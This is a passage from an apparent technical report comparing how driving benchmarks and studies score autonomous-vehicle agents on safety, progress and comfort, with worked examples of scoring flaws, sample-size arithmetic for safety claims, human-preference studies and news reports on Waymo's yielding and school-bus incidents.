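The collision figures don't give a fair ranking of these agents because the studies measure them differently. Bouton and colleagues count collisions per trip through one junction, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues count them per car in scenes of about nine seconds. The study of the agent with adjustable styles counts them per unit of driving time. Li and Okhrin mostly report estimated risk, which can be high even in a scene without a collision.

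The tests differ even more in difficulty. Asodia and colleagues' 5 per cent comes from crossings where many people run out from behind a parked vehicle, while most of the recorded Waymo scenes are probably uneventful. Their car and the one with adjustable styles also have to interpret camera images, whereas the other agents receive the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly. Training ranged from one million steps for Bouton and colleagues to two billion for Rothenhäusler and colleagues.

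Comfort figures have the same problem. Braoui and colleagues average jerk over a drive in which the speed changes once a second, while Rothenhäusler and colleagues check jerk against a maximum ten times a second. A car could have a low average jerk and still brake abruptly at every red light.

Comparisons within a study are more reliable because the agents face the same scenes and are measured in the same way, but they still depend on the alternatives the team chose. A limit on risk looks better when the penalty it is compared with is poorly tuned. Only Bouton and colleagues varied the penalty to see how well ordinary learning could do, and their filtered car reached combinations of safety and speed that no penalty in the range they tried produced.

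## How driving benchmarks score several values together

Public driving benchmarks test every program in the same scenes and usually combine several results into one score. The scoring formula, like a reward, sets how much a collision matters relative to a late arrival.

Three of the main benchmarks are the CARLA Leaderboard, nuPlan and NAVSIM. The CARLA Leaderboard runs cars along routes through simulated towns. nuPlan, from the self-driving company Motional, uses 15-second scenes from recorded human driving, with the tested program driving instead of the person. NAVSIM also uses recorded scenes, but the program produces a four-second plan, and NAVSIM scores the result of following it.

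### Terms that multiply and terms that are averaged

nuPlan and NAVSIM score a scene in the same general way:

score = (product of the multipliers) × (weighted average of the other terms)

Every term lies between 0 and 1. A multiplier of 0 makes the whole score 0, while a 0 in the average only removes that term's share. *Driving on Registers* (2026) notes that averaging allows compromises, for example between comfort and progress.

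The table follows the current documents: CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, Motional's *nuplan-devkit* and, for NAVSIM's second version, *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* by Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025).

| Value | CARLA Leaderboard 2.1 | nuPlan | NAVSIM v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | Multiplied: share of the route completed, penalty for driving too slowly | Multiplied: at least 20 per cent of the human driver's progress. Averaged: progress (5 of 16) | Averaged: progress (5 of 16) |
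| Safety | Multiplied: collisions | Multiplied: at-fault collisions. Averaged: time to collision (5 of 16) | Multiplied: at-fault collisions. Averaged: time to collision (5 of 16) |
| Comfort | None | Averaged (2 of 16) | Averaged: two terms (4 of 16) |
| Traffic rules | Multiplied: red lights, stop signs, emergency vehicles | Multiplied: direction of travel, staying on the road. Averaged: speed limit (4 of 16) | Multiplied: direction of travel, staying on the road, traffic lights. Averaged: lane keeping (2 of 16) |

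Motional's table lists a weight of 5 for direction of travel, but its text describes the term as a multiplier. *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) also treats it as a multiplier, and the weights there add up to 16.

None of the three benchmarks has a term for giving way to a pedestrian. The car in the earlier example, which drove past a waiting person at a constant 8 metres per second, would lose no points at that crossing, and its steady speed would count as comfortable. Under nuPlan's definition of fault, a collision with the side of a moving car counts against the car only if the car isn't fully inside one lane. A car that should have stopped may therefore keep its full collision score if a pedestrian on a crossing walks into its side.

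NAVSIM v2 allows for exceptions to norms by giving the tested program full marks for any rule the human driver broke in the same scene. Cao and colleagues give the example of briefly entering the opposite lane to get around an obstacle, a case like the fallen cyclist and the solid line. This filter doesn't compare how badly each driver broke the rule. If the human entered the opposite lane for a second, a program that stayed there for the whole scene would also get full marks for that rule. *DriveFuture* (2026) distinguishes scores from before and after a correction to this filter, so two published NAVSIM v2 scores may not be comparable.

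### One pedestrian or half a route

CARLA's driving score for a route is R × P, where R is the percentage of the route completed and P is the infraction penalty:

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is the coefficient for that type. The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, 0.6 for hitting a fixed object, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign.

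| Drive | Route completed | Penalty P | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole route, one pedestrian hit | 100 | 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 | 50 |
| Half the route, no infractions | 50 | 1 | 50 |

The two drives score the same, although one car injured somebody and the other failed to arrive. CARLA also publishes route completion and the infraction penalty separately, and the drives differ on those figures. But the leaderboard ranks entries by their average driving score over all routes.

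The more infractions a car has already committed, the less each new one lowers its score. Hitting a second pedestrian lowers the score from 50 to 33, and hitting a third lowers it to 25. Running a red light takes 29 points off an otherwise clean route, but only 8 if the car has already hit a pedestrian.

CARLA introduced this formula in March 2025 because teams had learned to exploit the old one, which multiplied the score by a fixed factor for each infraction. Suppose a car hits two vehicles in each half of a route. Under the old formula, with a factor of 0.6 per collision, stopping halfway would earn 50 × 0.6² = 18 points, while finishing would earn 100 × 0.6⁴ = 13. Under the new formula, stopping would earn 21 points and finishing would earn 26.

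The new formula removes the incentive to stop early when infractions are spread evenly along the route, but the incentive can remain when the danger lies at the end. A car with no infractions after 80 per cent of the route scores 80 if it stops there, but 50 if it finishes and hits a pedestrian on the way. The formula can also favour a collision over stopping. A car that can get past the 40 per cent mark only by hitting a pedestrian scores 40 if it stops there and 50 if it hits the pedestrian and finishes.

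### A comfort failure in a weighted average

nuPlan's comfort term is 1 if the car stays within every limit on acceleration, turning and jerk during the scene, and 0 otherwise. If a car jolts its passengers but does everything else perfectly, the comfort term drops out of the average:

(5 × 1 + 5 × 1 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 16 = 0.875

A perfectly smooth car that covers only 60 per cent of the distance the human driver covered gets the same score:

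(5 × 1 + 5 × 0.6 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 16 = 0.875

A designer who saw only the score couldn't tell whether to work on the car's braking or its hesitancy. The comfort term is also the same for one jolt as for twenty, so a car that has already exceeded a limit can't improve its comfort score by driving smoothly for the rest of the scene.

Motional based nuPlan's comfort limits on human driving. The limits allow braking at up to 4.05 m/s² and sideways acceleration of up to 4.89 m/s², whereas Li and Okhrin consider only accelerations up to 2 m/s² tolerable. Passing therefore means roughly that the car was no rougher than a human driver can be, and some passengers would still find that unpleasant.

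In NAVSIM v2, failing only one of the two comfort terms also gives 0.875, and failing only those two gives 0.75. NAVSIM then scores the program again from several artificial starting points, prepared in advance around the place the human driver reached after four seconds. It averages these scores, giving more weight to starting points close to where the program's plan would have taken the car, and multiplies the average by the first score. A program that fails only the two comfort terms throughout gets 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, so comfort affects the final score more than its weight of 4 in 16 suggests.

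Cao and colleagues designed this second stage to approximate a full simulation with less computation. Across 83 driving programs, the two-stage scores had a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. They left traffic lights, lane keeping and one comfort term out of this comparison because nuPlan can't score them. A correlation between total scores doesn't show that two benchmarks agree on safety or on comfort.

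### Why a gate does not put safety first

Within a single scene, a gate ranks safety strictly first, since no amount of progress can make up for hitting a pedestrian. But the benchmark averages scores over scenes, so progress in other scenes can make up for the collision.

Suppose a brisk car drives perfectly in 98 scenes out of 100 and hits a pedestrian in the other two. It averages 0.98. A cautious car never hits anyone but covers only 90 per cent of the human driver's distance, so it gets (5 + 4.5 + 4 + 2)/16, or about 0.97, in every scene. The brisk car ranks higher, although the cautious car would rank higher if safety came first. With this scoring, the cautious car would rank higher only if the brisk car hit somebody in more than about 3 per cent of scenes.

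A gate also gives the same score to every failure it covers. nuPlan gives zero for hitting a pedestrian, for leaving the road by more than 30 centimetres and for making less than 20 per cent of the human driver's progress. If the human drove on, a tested car that spends the whole scene waiting for a pedestrian gets the same zero as one that hits the pedestrian.

These details affect real driving programs because teams build the programs to score well on benchmarks. PDM-Closed, a planner by Dauner and colleagues, generates 15 possible trajectories, scores each with a function that closely resembles nuPlan's, and follows the best one. A planner that combined PDM-Closed with a learned component won the 2023 nuPlan competition. In a program like this, the benchmark's weights determine how the car trades one value against another, whether or not anybody chose them for that purpose.

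### Newer benchmarks

NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) compares driving programs in scenes reconstructed from real recordings, where each decision changes what the program sees next. The scenes last about 20 seconds on one challenge track and 5.5 seconds on the other, according to *Argus* (2026). *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) reports a scene score from AlpaSim's evaluator, along with its rates of leaving the road and of at-fault collisions, which exclude being hit from behind.

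The challenge's private leaderboard ranks entries by a Policy Capability Score (*Lao Siji*, 2026). The score is based on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a person's ability from their answers to questions of varying difficulty. The score may compare programs more fairly when some scenes are much harder than others. But it puts all programs on one scale of ability, so a low score could mean that a program is dangerous or merely slow.

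HUGSIM, another benchmark with reconstructed scenes, multiplies route completion by a score for safety and comfort averaged over the drive. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes HUGSIM and uses a simpler formula for its own simulator, the completion rate minus the collision rate and the off-road rate. In that formula, one more collision lowers the score as much as one more failure to arrive.

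Bench2Drive comes closest to reporting each value separately. It runs 220 short routes in CARLA and publishes a success rate, a driving score, an efficiency score and a comfort score. Efficiency compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic at 20 points along the route, according to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). Comfort is the share of trajectory segments that stay within limits on acceleration, jerk and turning. The driving score still depends on whether the protocol counts slow driving as an infraction. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites a program whose driving score is 65.89 when it does and 73.86 when slow driving counts only towards efficiency.

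The success rate measures how often an agent both arrives and obeys the rules. Two published descriptions of it leave out comfort but differ on which infractions it covers. *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions only safety-critical ones, while *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* counts any infraction.

### From separate pass rates to a joint one

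To test several values together, a team needs a pass criterion for each value and a record of which criteria the car met in each episode. Separate totals aren't enough. Suppose a car arrives on time in 90 of 100 episodes, drives safely in 85 and drives comfortably in 80. The number of episodes in which it does all three depends on how the failures overlap:

| How the 10, 15 and 20 failures overlap | Episodes with a failure | Joint pass rate |
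|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 20 | 80 per cent |
| As independent events would | About 39 | About 61 per cent |
| Not at all | 45 | 55 per cent |

The joint pass rate can't exceed the lowest pass rate on any single criterion. For k criteria, it also can't fall below zero or below the sum of the separate rates minus (k − 1). This range widens quickly as criteria are added. With ten criteria and a pass rate of 95 per cent on each, the joint rate can be anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent.

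When values conflict, the true figure is likely to be near the bottom of the range, because failures on different values tend to occur in different episodes. Braking hard for a pedestrian makes a car pass on safety but fail on comfort, and waiting at a busy crossing makes it pass on safety but fail on time. The three rates average 85 per cent in every row of the table, so an averaged score wouldn't reveal the difference.

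Dauner and colleagues tested PDM-Hybrid, an extension of PDM-Closed, in 1,118 nuPlan scenes. When other vehicles reacted to it, the planner avoided at-fault collisions in about 98 per cent of scenes, kept a safe time to collision in 93 per cent and stayed within the comfort limits in 95 per cent. By the same calculation, it passed all three in somewhere between about 86 and 93 per cent of scenes. Its progress score of 90 can't be included because it is an average. The planner may have covered 90 per cent of the human driver's distance in every scene, or all of it in most scenes and much less in a few.

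### Training with ranked requirements

*Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) reports results for growing sets of requirements, showing how much the joint rate can fall. The researchers trained a simulated race car to complete a lap under three ranks of requirements: safety (never hit a wall), the target (finish the lap in time) and comfort (five rules about speed, steering and lane position).

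The training reward uses a *potential*, a number that describes how good the current state is. Each requirement adds its own score, between 0 and 1, multiplied by the scores of all higher-ranked requirements. Suppose the car is safe (1) and halfway round (0.5), and meets two comfort rules to degrees of 1 and 0.5. The potential is then

1 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.25

If the car touches a wall, its safety score and the whole potential are both 0. At each step, the car's reward is the increase in potential, plus a basic reward for reaching the target.

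Berducci and colleagues prove that, without discounting, the best policy under this reward is also best under the basic reward alone. The increases and decreases in potential largely cancel out over a drive, so in theory they guide learning without changing the goal. The best policy therefore never gives up any of the basic reward for comfort. But the experiments used a default discount factor of 0.99, so the changes no longer cancel. The car in effect receives about 1 per cent of the potential at every step, which may be why the comfort rules changed its driving as much as they did.

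The team tested each trained car in 50 random episodes:

| Training reward | Safe | Safe and finished | Safe, finished and comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked requirements | 97% | 73% | 33% |
| Fixed equal weights | 99% | 69% | 32% |
| Fixed weights, safety highest | 96% | 75% | 35% |
| Written by experts | 74% | 74% | 20% |

The car is thus safe in 97 per cent of episodes but meets all three kinds of requirement in only 33 per cent. The last column needs some caution because its figures must rest on a stricter criterion than the paper's formal definition. Under that definition, every episode satisfies the comfort rules, which only encourage certain behaviour. The ranked reward did no better than fixed weights on this task. On the harder task of following another car, the car trained with the ranked reward met all three kinds of requirement in 46 per cent of episodes, compared with 35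 and 37 per cent for the fixed weights.

Berducci and colleagues also trained cars without the comfort rules and measured the share of each episode in which the car happened to follow them:

| Comfort rule | Trained with comfort rules | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the centre | 39% | 33% |
| Stay above the minimum speed | 48% | 89% |
| Stay below the maximum speed | 99% | 36% |
| Steer gently | 27% | 8% |
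| Change commands smoothly | 70% | 32% |

The average over the five rules rose from 40 to 57 per cent. The team concludes that comfort rules help in every task, but the car kept to the minimum speed much less often with them. When following another car, it also kept the minimum distance 55 per cent of the time, down from 85 per cent without the rules. A single average for comfort would have hidden both losses.

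To compare cars, the team used a score that counts safety as 1, the target as ½ and comfort as up to ¼. This preserves the ranking within a single episode, since an unsafe episode can never reach 1. Averaging over episodes does not preserve it, as with nuPlan's gates. A car that drives perfectly in two episodes out of three and crashes in the third after a comfortable ride averages 1.25, the same as a car that is always safe and comfortable but never reaches its target.

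### Conflict scenes, changed rankings and unseen maps

A high joint pass rate may only mean that the test was easy. On an empty road, a car can arrive quickly, safely and smoothly, whichever of these its designers ranked first. To learn how the car handles conflicts between values, a team needs scenes where doing better on one means doing worse on another, such as a crossing where yielding to a steady stream of pedestrians would make the car late.

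Scenes that are hard to drive don't necessarily contain a conflict between values. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* selects 100 difficult scenes from AlpaSim's 913 public ones by adding standardised measures of the recorded car's speed and how much it turned. A slow approach to a hesitant pedestrian on a straight road would count as easy by this measure.

A team can also change the ranking, train a new car and check whether its behaviour changes to match. On the four routes described earlier, a car trained with safety first should take the long clean route, and one trained with achievement first should take the short route. If both take the same route, the ranking isn't affecting the training. A full test needs routes that put each pair of values in conflict. These four can't show whether a car that puts safety first ranks comfort above achievement, because the long clean route beats the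 cobbled lane on both.

Changing the weights in a benchmark's formula changes the scores, and possibly the order of the leaderboard, but not how the cars drive. If nuPlan raised the weight of comfort from 2 to 10, the score of the car that jolts its passengers would drop from 0.875 to about 0.58.

When retraining isn't possible, a tester can estimate the priorities that a car's behaviour implies. Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, does this for a program that brakes when its estimate of danger passes a threshold. For example, a slightly lower threshold might make the car stop for one more pedestrian but also make 99 more needless stops. If the current threshold is the best one for its designers' priorities, they must consider a missed pedestrian about 99 times as bad as a needless stop. If safety is then ranked higher, this ratio should rise. The method assumes that the threshold is optimal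 for somebody's priorities, and Bontempi tested it on simulated agents.

Finally, the test should use places that were not used in training or in choosing the weights. Weights that work on one street can fail on another, as happened with the multi-valued car. CARLA requires teams to pass a qualifying test on an unseen map before they enter the main competition. nuPlan's recordings come from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and its developers keep some drives for testing. Testing on new drives in a familiar city is weaker than testing in a new city, where crossings and pedestrians' habits may differ.

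### Similar scores and different driving

Reporting a separate result for each value would distinguish the car that hit a pedestrian from the one that stopped halfway, but it can't separate two cars that drive differently and get the same results. For example, one car may always pass behind a crossing pedestrian while another squeezes past in front, with equal travel times and no collisions.

Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, propose a way to find such pairs among policies on a Pareto front. They record 50 runs of each policy, and a neural network condenses each run into three numbers that describe its pattern of states and actions. Averaging these numbers over a policy's runs gives its position in a "behaviour space". They then check whether policies with similar value vectors are also close together in that space.

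Two measures compare how policies are arranged by value and by behaviour, and both equal 1 when every policy has the same nearest neighbours in the two spaces. *Continuity* falls when policies with similar values behave differently, and *trustworthiness* falls when policies that behave alike have very different values. A scatter plot shows individual pairs of policies, so a designer can look for pairs that are close in value but far apart in behaviour and watch recordings of them.

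In a grid-world where a submarine can collect treasure to its left or its right, the two measures were only about 0.5, because neighbouring policies on the front went in opposite directions. In a version without this split, both were close to 1. For a simulated one-legged hopping robot with 160 policies, both were about 0.95, but the plot still showed neighbouring policies that moved quite differently. One lunged forward with large, abrupt movements, while its neighbour stayed more upright and moved smoothly. A good overall score therefore doesn't rule out important differences between two particular policies.

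Mone and colleagues didn't test driving agents. Their method also doesn't determine whether a difference matters, and they leave that judgement to people who know the application. In driving, a flagged pair could reveal a norm the designers forgot to measure, such as giving way.

### How many episodes a safety claim needs

A longer test without a collision is stronger evidence that collisions are rare. If the true chance of a collision in an episode is p, the chance of n episodes without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After n episodes without a collision, a tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n.

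| Episodes without a collision | Highest plausible collision rate |
|---|---|
| 50, as in Berducci and colleagues' tests | 6 per cent |
| 220, the routes in Bench2Drive | 1.4 per cent |
| 1,118, the nuPlan scenes used by Dauner and colleagues | 0.27 per cent |
| 30,000 | 0.01 per cent |

To claim that a car hits fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters, a team needs 30,000 encounters without a collision. If only one episode in ten includes a pedestrian near the car's path, the team needs 300,000 episodes. A single collision in n encounters raises the upper limit on the collision rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the team would need about 47,000 encounters for the same claim.

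Comparing two cars is harder still. If one hits a pedestrian in 1 of 1,000 encounters and the other in 1 of 2,000, testing each in 10,000 encounters would produce about ten collisions for the first and five for the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Estimating a joint pass rate takes far fewer episodes because failures are more common. With 220 routes and a joint pass rate of 60 per cent, the margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points.

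The 3/n rule also assumes that the episodes are independent and resemble the traffic the claim is about. Running the same recorded scene 1,000 times doesn't count as encountering 1,000 different pedestrians. A team can find failures sooner by filling its test with people who run out from behind parked vehicles, but the resulting collision rate applies only to those scenes, not to ordinary trips.

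## Human judgements and records of cars on the road

A car can do well on a benchmark and still drive in a way that people dislike. To find out whether a scoring formula matches human judgement, researchers show people two drives through the same scene, ask which is better, and count how often the formula gives the preferred drive the higher score.

### Sixty-five drivers compare videos

*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) is an early study of this kind from Motional, the company behind nuPlan. The researchers simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic scenes. They recruited 65 people online, each with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, and asked them which of two videos showed the more reasonable driving. They collected 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs of videos, or about 24 per pair.

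The annotators often agreed. In 763 pairs, more than 90 per cent of them chose the same video, but in 180 pairs, at most 60 per cent chose the more popular one.

The team then tested how well 14 driving rules could predict the majority's choice. Experts who had not seen the answers had ranked the rules in a rulebook, a format from Censi and colleagues. The rulebook left 118 pairs undecided, mostly because it doesn't rank clearance on the left against clearance on the right. It correctly predicted the majority's choice in 78.9 per cent of the other pairs. For comparison, the team fitted several models to the answers, including one that applies linear weights to the rule violations. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on scenes that were not used to fit the models. For these results, a small decision tree settled the pairs that the rulebook left undecided.

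| Method | All pairs | Annotators almost evenly split | Annotators almost unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 82.3 | 60.9 | 93.3 |
| Fitted linear weights | 79.1 | 54.3 | 90.4 |
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4 | 57.4 | 86.8 |

The median annotator agreed with the majority label 84.1 per cent of the time, though this figure is slightly inflated because each annotator's own answers helped to set the labels. On this evidence, a ranking and a set of weights predict people's choices about equally well.

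The methods make different mistakes, however. In one pair of drives, the car hit a vehicle in one and a pedestrian in the other, and 29 of 34 annotators preferred the drive that hit the vehicle. The rulebook also rated that drive better, but the fitted weights and the random forest both rated it worse. In another pair, the car passed far too close to a vehicle on its right in one drive and strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road in the other. All 14 annotators preferred the slight straying, but the rulebook rated the close pass better because its rule about the side of the road ranks above its rule about clearance. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a violation of a higher-ranked rule when it is small enough, which resembles the thresholds that Tercan and Prabhu study.

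The answers also revealed faults in the rules. One rule required so much distance from people on the pavement that the car changed lanes to comply, and none of 14 annotators preferred that drive. For people on the road, 33 of 34 annotators preferred a car that passed closer but much more slowly, so the rule should have depended more on speed. The rulebook also required yielding to vehicles but not to pedestrians at a crossing, a gap the team noticed only when it examined the comparisons. The 19 rules of Chang and colleagues, published five years later, have the same gap.

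The videos limited what people could judge. They didn't always show clearly whether the car had hit something, and Helou and colleagues note that comfort and speed are hard to assess in a simulation. The other road users also never reacted to the car.

### Human ratings for newer benchmarks

In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the NAVSIM v2 benchmark's score with human choices between two four-second paths, one taken by a human driver and the other drawn from a fixed library. The score matched the human choice in only 41.4 per cent of 1,166 test pairs, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

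Part of the reason is the lane-keeping term, which falls to zero when a car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds. Human drivers do this to get around a stopped vehicle. But the team had looked for scenes in which the human driver scored badly on lane keeping or progress, so the 41.4 per cent figure reflects the formula's weak spots, not its usual performance. The "human choice" came from one person, the paper's main author, and the team did not measure whether others would agree.

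Song and colleagues trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to judge the pairs, and it matched 76.0 per cent of the annotator's choices. By their count, the annotator preferred the human driver's path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, so always picking that path would have matched 78.2 per cent. The model's input didn't identify the human's path, but the model may have learned to recognise human driving instead of assessing the circumstances.

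Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, instead asked annotators whether a human driver's behaviour was reasonable in context. They collected 33,577 two-second samples, again from scenes where human driving scored badly under the rules. Annotators accepted crossing a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck, for example, but not creeping too close to pedestrians during a right turn. They judged about 15 per cent of the samples unreasonable. The paper doesn't report how many annotators took part or how closely they agreed.

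On a test set of 1,083 samples, the team measured how often each formula scored a reasonable sample above an unreasonable one. NAVSIM v2's score did so 57.7 per cent of the time and DriveJudge 78.9 per cent, where chance would give 50 per cent. DriveJudge uses a vision-language model only to select which of seven rules matter in a scene, and ordinary code then scores the car on those rules. This handles exceptions such as the stopped truck without a separate clause for each. It also creates a new risk that the model wrongly leaves out a rule, which then has no effect on the score. The model's instructions describe the collision rule as always critical, but the formula does not enforce this.

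Sun and colleagues also tested DriveJudge on the DriveCritic pairs, after removing 304 that they considered too ambiguous, such as a car creeping forward compared with one standing still. DriveJudge matched 82.8 per cent of the annotator's choices. The published figures suggest that the filter was lopsided. A measure that always favours the human driver's path was right on 70.53 per cent of the 862 remaining pairs, or 608. The annotator had preferred the human's path in 912 of the original pairs, so all 304 removed pairs must have been among these. The original data also contained exactly 304 pairs in which the paths differed only in progress and the annotator preferred the slower, human one. If these were the pairs removed, the test no longer contains any case where caution alone made a path the better choice. The filter also raised NAVSIM's score from 41.4 to 56.5 per cent, although the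 number of pairs NAVSIM judged correctly hardly changed (about 483 before and 487 after).

Waymo's dataset, *WOD-E2E*, uses grades instead of comparisons. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) selected 4,021 rare situations from real driving, such as animals on the road or cyclists losing control. Trained raters graded three possible paths in each situation, starting from 10 points. They deducted two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A near miss therefore gets an 8, as does a safe path with needless braking and hesitation. Raters could deduct more when a path had several faults. The description of the labelling doesn't include the number of raters or how closely they agreed.

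A driving program's plan earns the grade of a nearby rated path, minus a deduction if it lies more than a set distance from that path. The minimum score is 4, so a plan that follows a path graded 1 scores the same as a plan unlike any of the three rated paths. A program called Poutine used this score as its reward in reinforcement learning, so the raters' deductions in effect became part of its value specification. It scored 7.99, the highest among the entries that Xu and colleagues describe in detail.

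Other studies collect judgements of safety alone, much as the simulated people in the earlier experiment judged each value separately. In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025), 2,164 people gave 141,628 ratings of the risk in short clips, on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers removed sequences of ratings that were inconsistent with the rest of the group, which improves data quality but hides some real disagreement. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) used only 21 participants, who viewed simplified overhead diagrams of seven scenes, to check whether a scripted safety ranking seemed reasonable. The survey was not meant to represent the public.

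### Waymo cars at a marked crossing

People in these studies judge videos and diagrams, but a reporter has also tested driverless cars on the street. Late in 2024, Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* filmed Waymo's driverless taxis at a marked crossing in San Francisco. Fowler stepped onto the crossing, looked at the approaching car and waited to see whether it would stop. In one week, more than a dozen cars drove past, sometimes while Fowler stood on a small island halfway across the road, according to the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*.

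*Waymos don't stop for pedestrians* (2025), a blog post on jmason.ie, relays a finding that the cars failed to stop for pedestrians 70 per cent of the time, along with Waymo's reply that its cars follow "social norms". If the dozen or so failures and the 70 per cent describe the same test, Fowler made about 20 attempts. With 14 failures in 20, the true rate at that crossing could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent. The test covers one pedestrian at one crossing, which isn't enough to estimate a rate for the city, but it shows that the failures were not isolated.

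Waymo's reply raises the question of which norm a car should follow. The law may require drivers to stop at a crossing where most don't, and a car that learned from those drivers might copy them. The reply would be more convincing with figures on how often human drivers stop at the same crossing. Even so, the figures would only show that the car was no worse than them, not that it respected pedestrian priority.

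More recent reports describe single events. In August 2026, the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* recorded that a Waymo car narrowly missed a toddler on a crossing and that no one was injured. FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection* also relays Austin police reports that Waymo cars ignored officers' hand signals and drove around barricades into closed construction zones. Such reports are not a random sample of Waymo's driving, since uneventful stops rarely make the news.

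### Making the cars more assertive

Waymo has changed how it balances caution against progress. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick of Waymo described making the cars "confidently assertive". MotorBiscuit quotes the company as saying the change was "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco", given how busy the city gets.

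Overcautious cars could delay their passengers. Jennifer Jeffries once sat in one for minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She told The Wall Street Journal that Waymos now manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver, but get closer to other cars than a human driver would. Marc Schreiber, who encountered one at a crossing, preferred the cars when they followed traffic law strictly. Other passengers report sharper acceleration and braking, so the ride may also have become less comfortable.

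This is the same conflict as the one between the short route and the long clean one. Waymo responds to the safety concern by saying that its cars have 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. That figure can't show whether the change made the cars less safe. Waymo would have to publish separate crash rates for the cautious and the assertive software on similar streets.

### Stopped school buses

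A stopped school bus is a clearer test of a norm than a person at the kerb, because a car must stop when the bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, with no need to infer what anyone intends.

In 2025, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta did not stay stopped for a bus on September 22. Schools in Austin counted 19 violations and schools in Atlanta counted six, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. Waymo updated its software by November 17, 2025 and filed a formal recall in December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to Wilson (2026) in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*. The defect could make a car pass a bus after first slowing or stopping. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that Waymo reported no collisions in its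 filing.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after the update. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) notes that the inquiry is not a finding against the company and that the public cannot see the total number of incidents.

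The update could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. Suppose the count covers three school months before the update, with one incident a month, and nine after it, with one every two months. The rate would have halved, but 60 per cent of the incidents would have come after the update. Still, a complete remedy would have left no incidents after it. Waymo's reply is also limited, because a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation.

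Some of the Austin cases may not be entirely Waymo's fault. Riggs, a researcher who had looked into them, calls some of the situations "a little more complex" in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents separately from NHTSA, has also opened an investigation of the Austin cases.

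### Two readings of the injury figures

The child in KQED's report was struck in Santa Monica on the day the investigation was announced. Riggs argued that Waymos obey the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed. A fleet can therefore break a norm about buses and still injure fewer people than human drivers, because the injury rate also depends on its speed and how quickly it brakes.

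Waymo has recorded 100 million driverless miles and claims 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes, MotorBiscuit reports. In July 2026, a report from Roosevelt House at Hunter College in New York disputed the company's safety claims. It counted 16 crashes with deaths or serious injuries among New York's nearly 120,000 taxis and other for-hire vehicles, and three among Waymo's fewer than 4,000 cars nationwide. Because Waymo's cars had driven far fewer miles, the report concluded that the company's rate was worse, according to Gothamist. Waymo questioned the report's method and its criteria for a "serious" injury.

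Three crashes are too few to give a precise rate. By the usual statistical calculation, a fleet that records three could have a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8 over the same distance. Kelly McGuinness, a co-author of the report, says that claims of Waymo's safety are weak because the cars "just haven't driven enough". The same objection applies to the report's own conclusion that the cars are more dangerous. The comparison is also between one city and several others, where speeds, streets and the number of pedestrians differ.

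Neither side's figures measure yielding, because they count only crashes.

### Why a breach doesn't reveal the car's values

Road records show that violations happen, and Waymo's account of its assertive cars shows that the company trades off caution against progress. They don't show what caused any particular violation, because operators publish little about their cars' training objectives.

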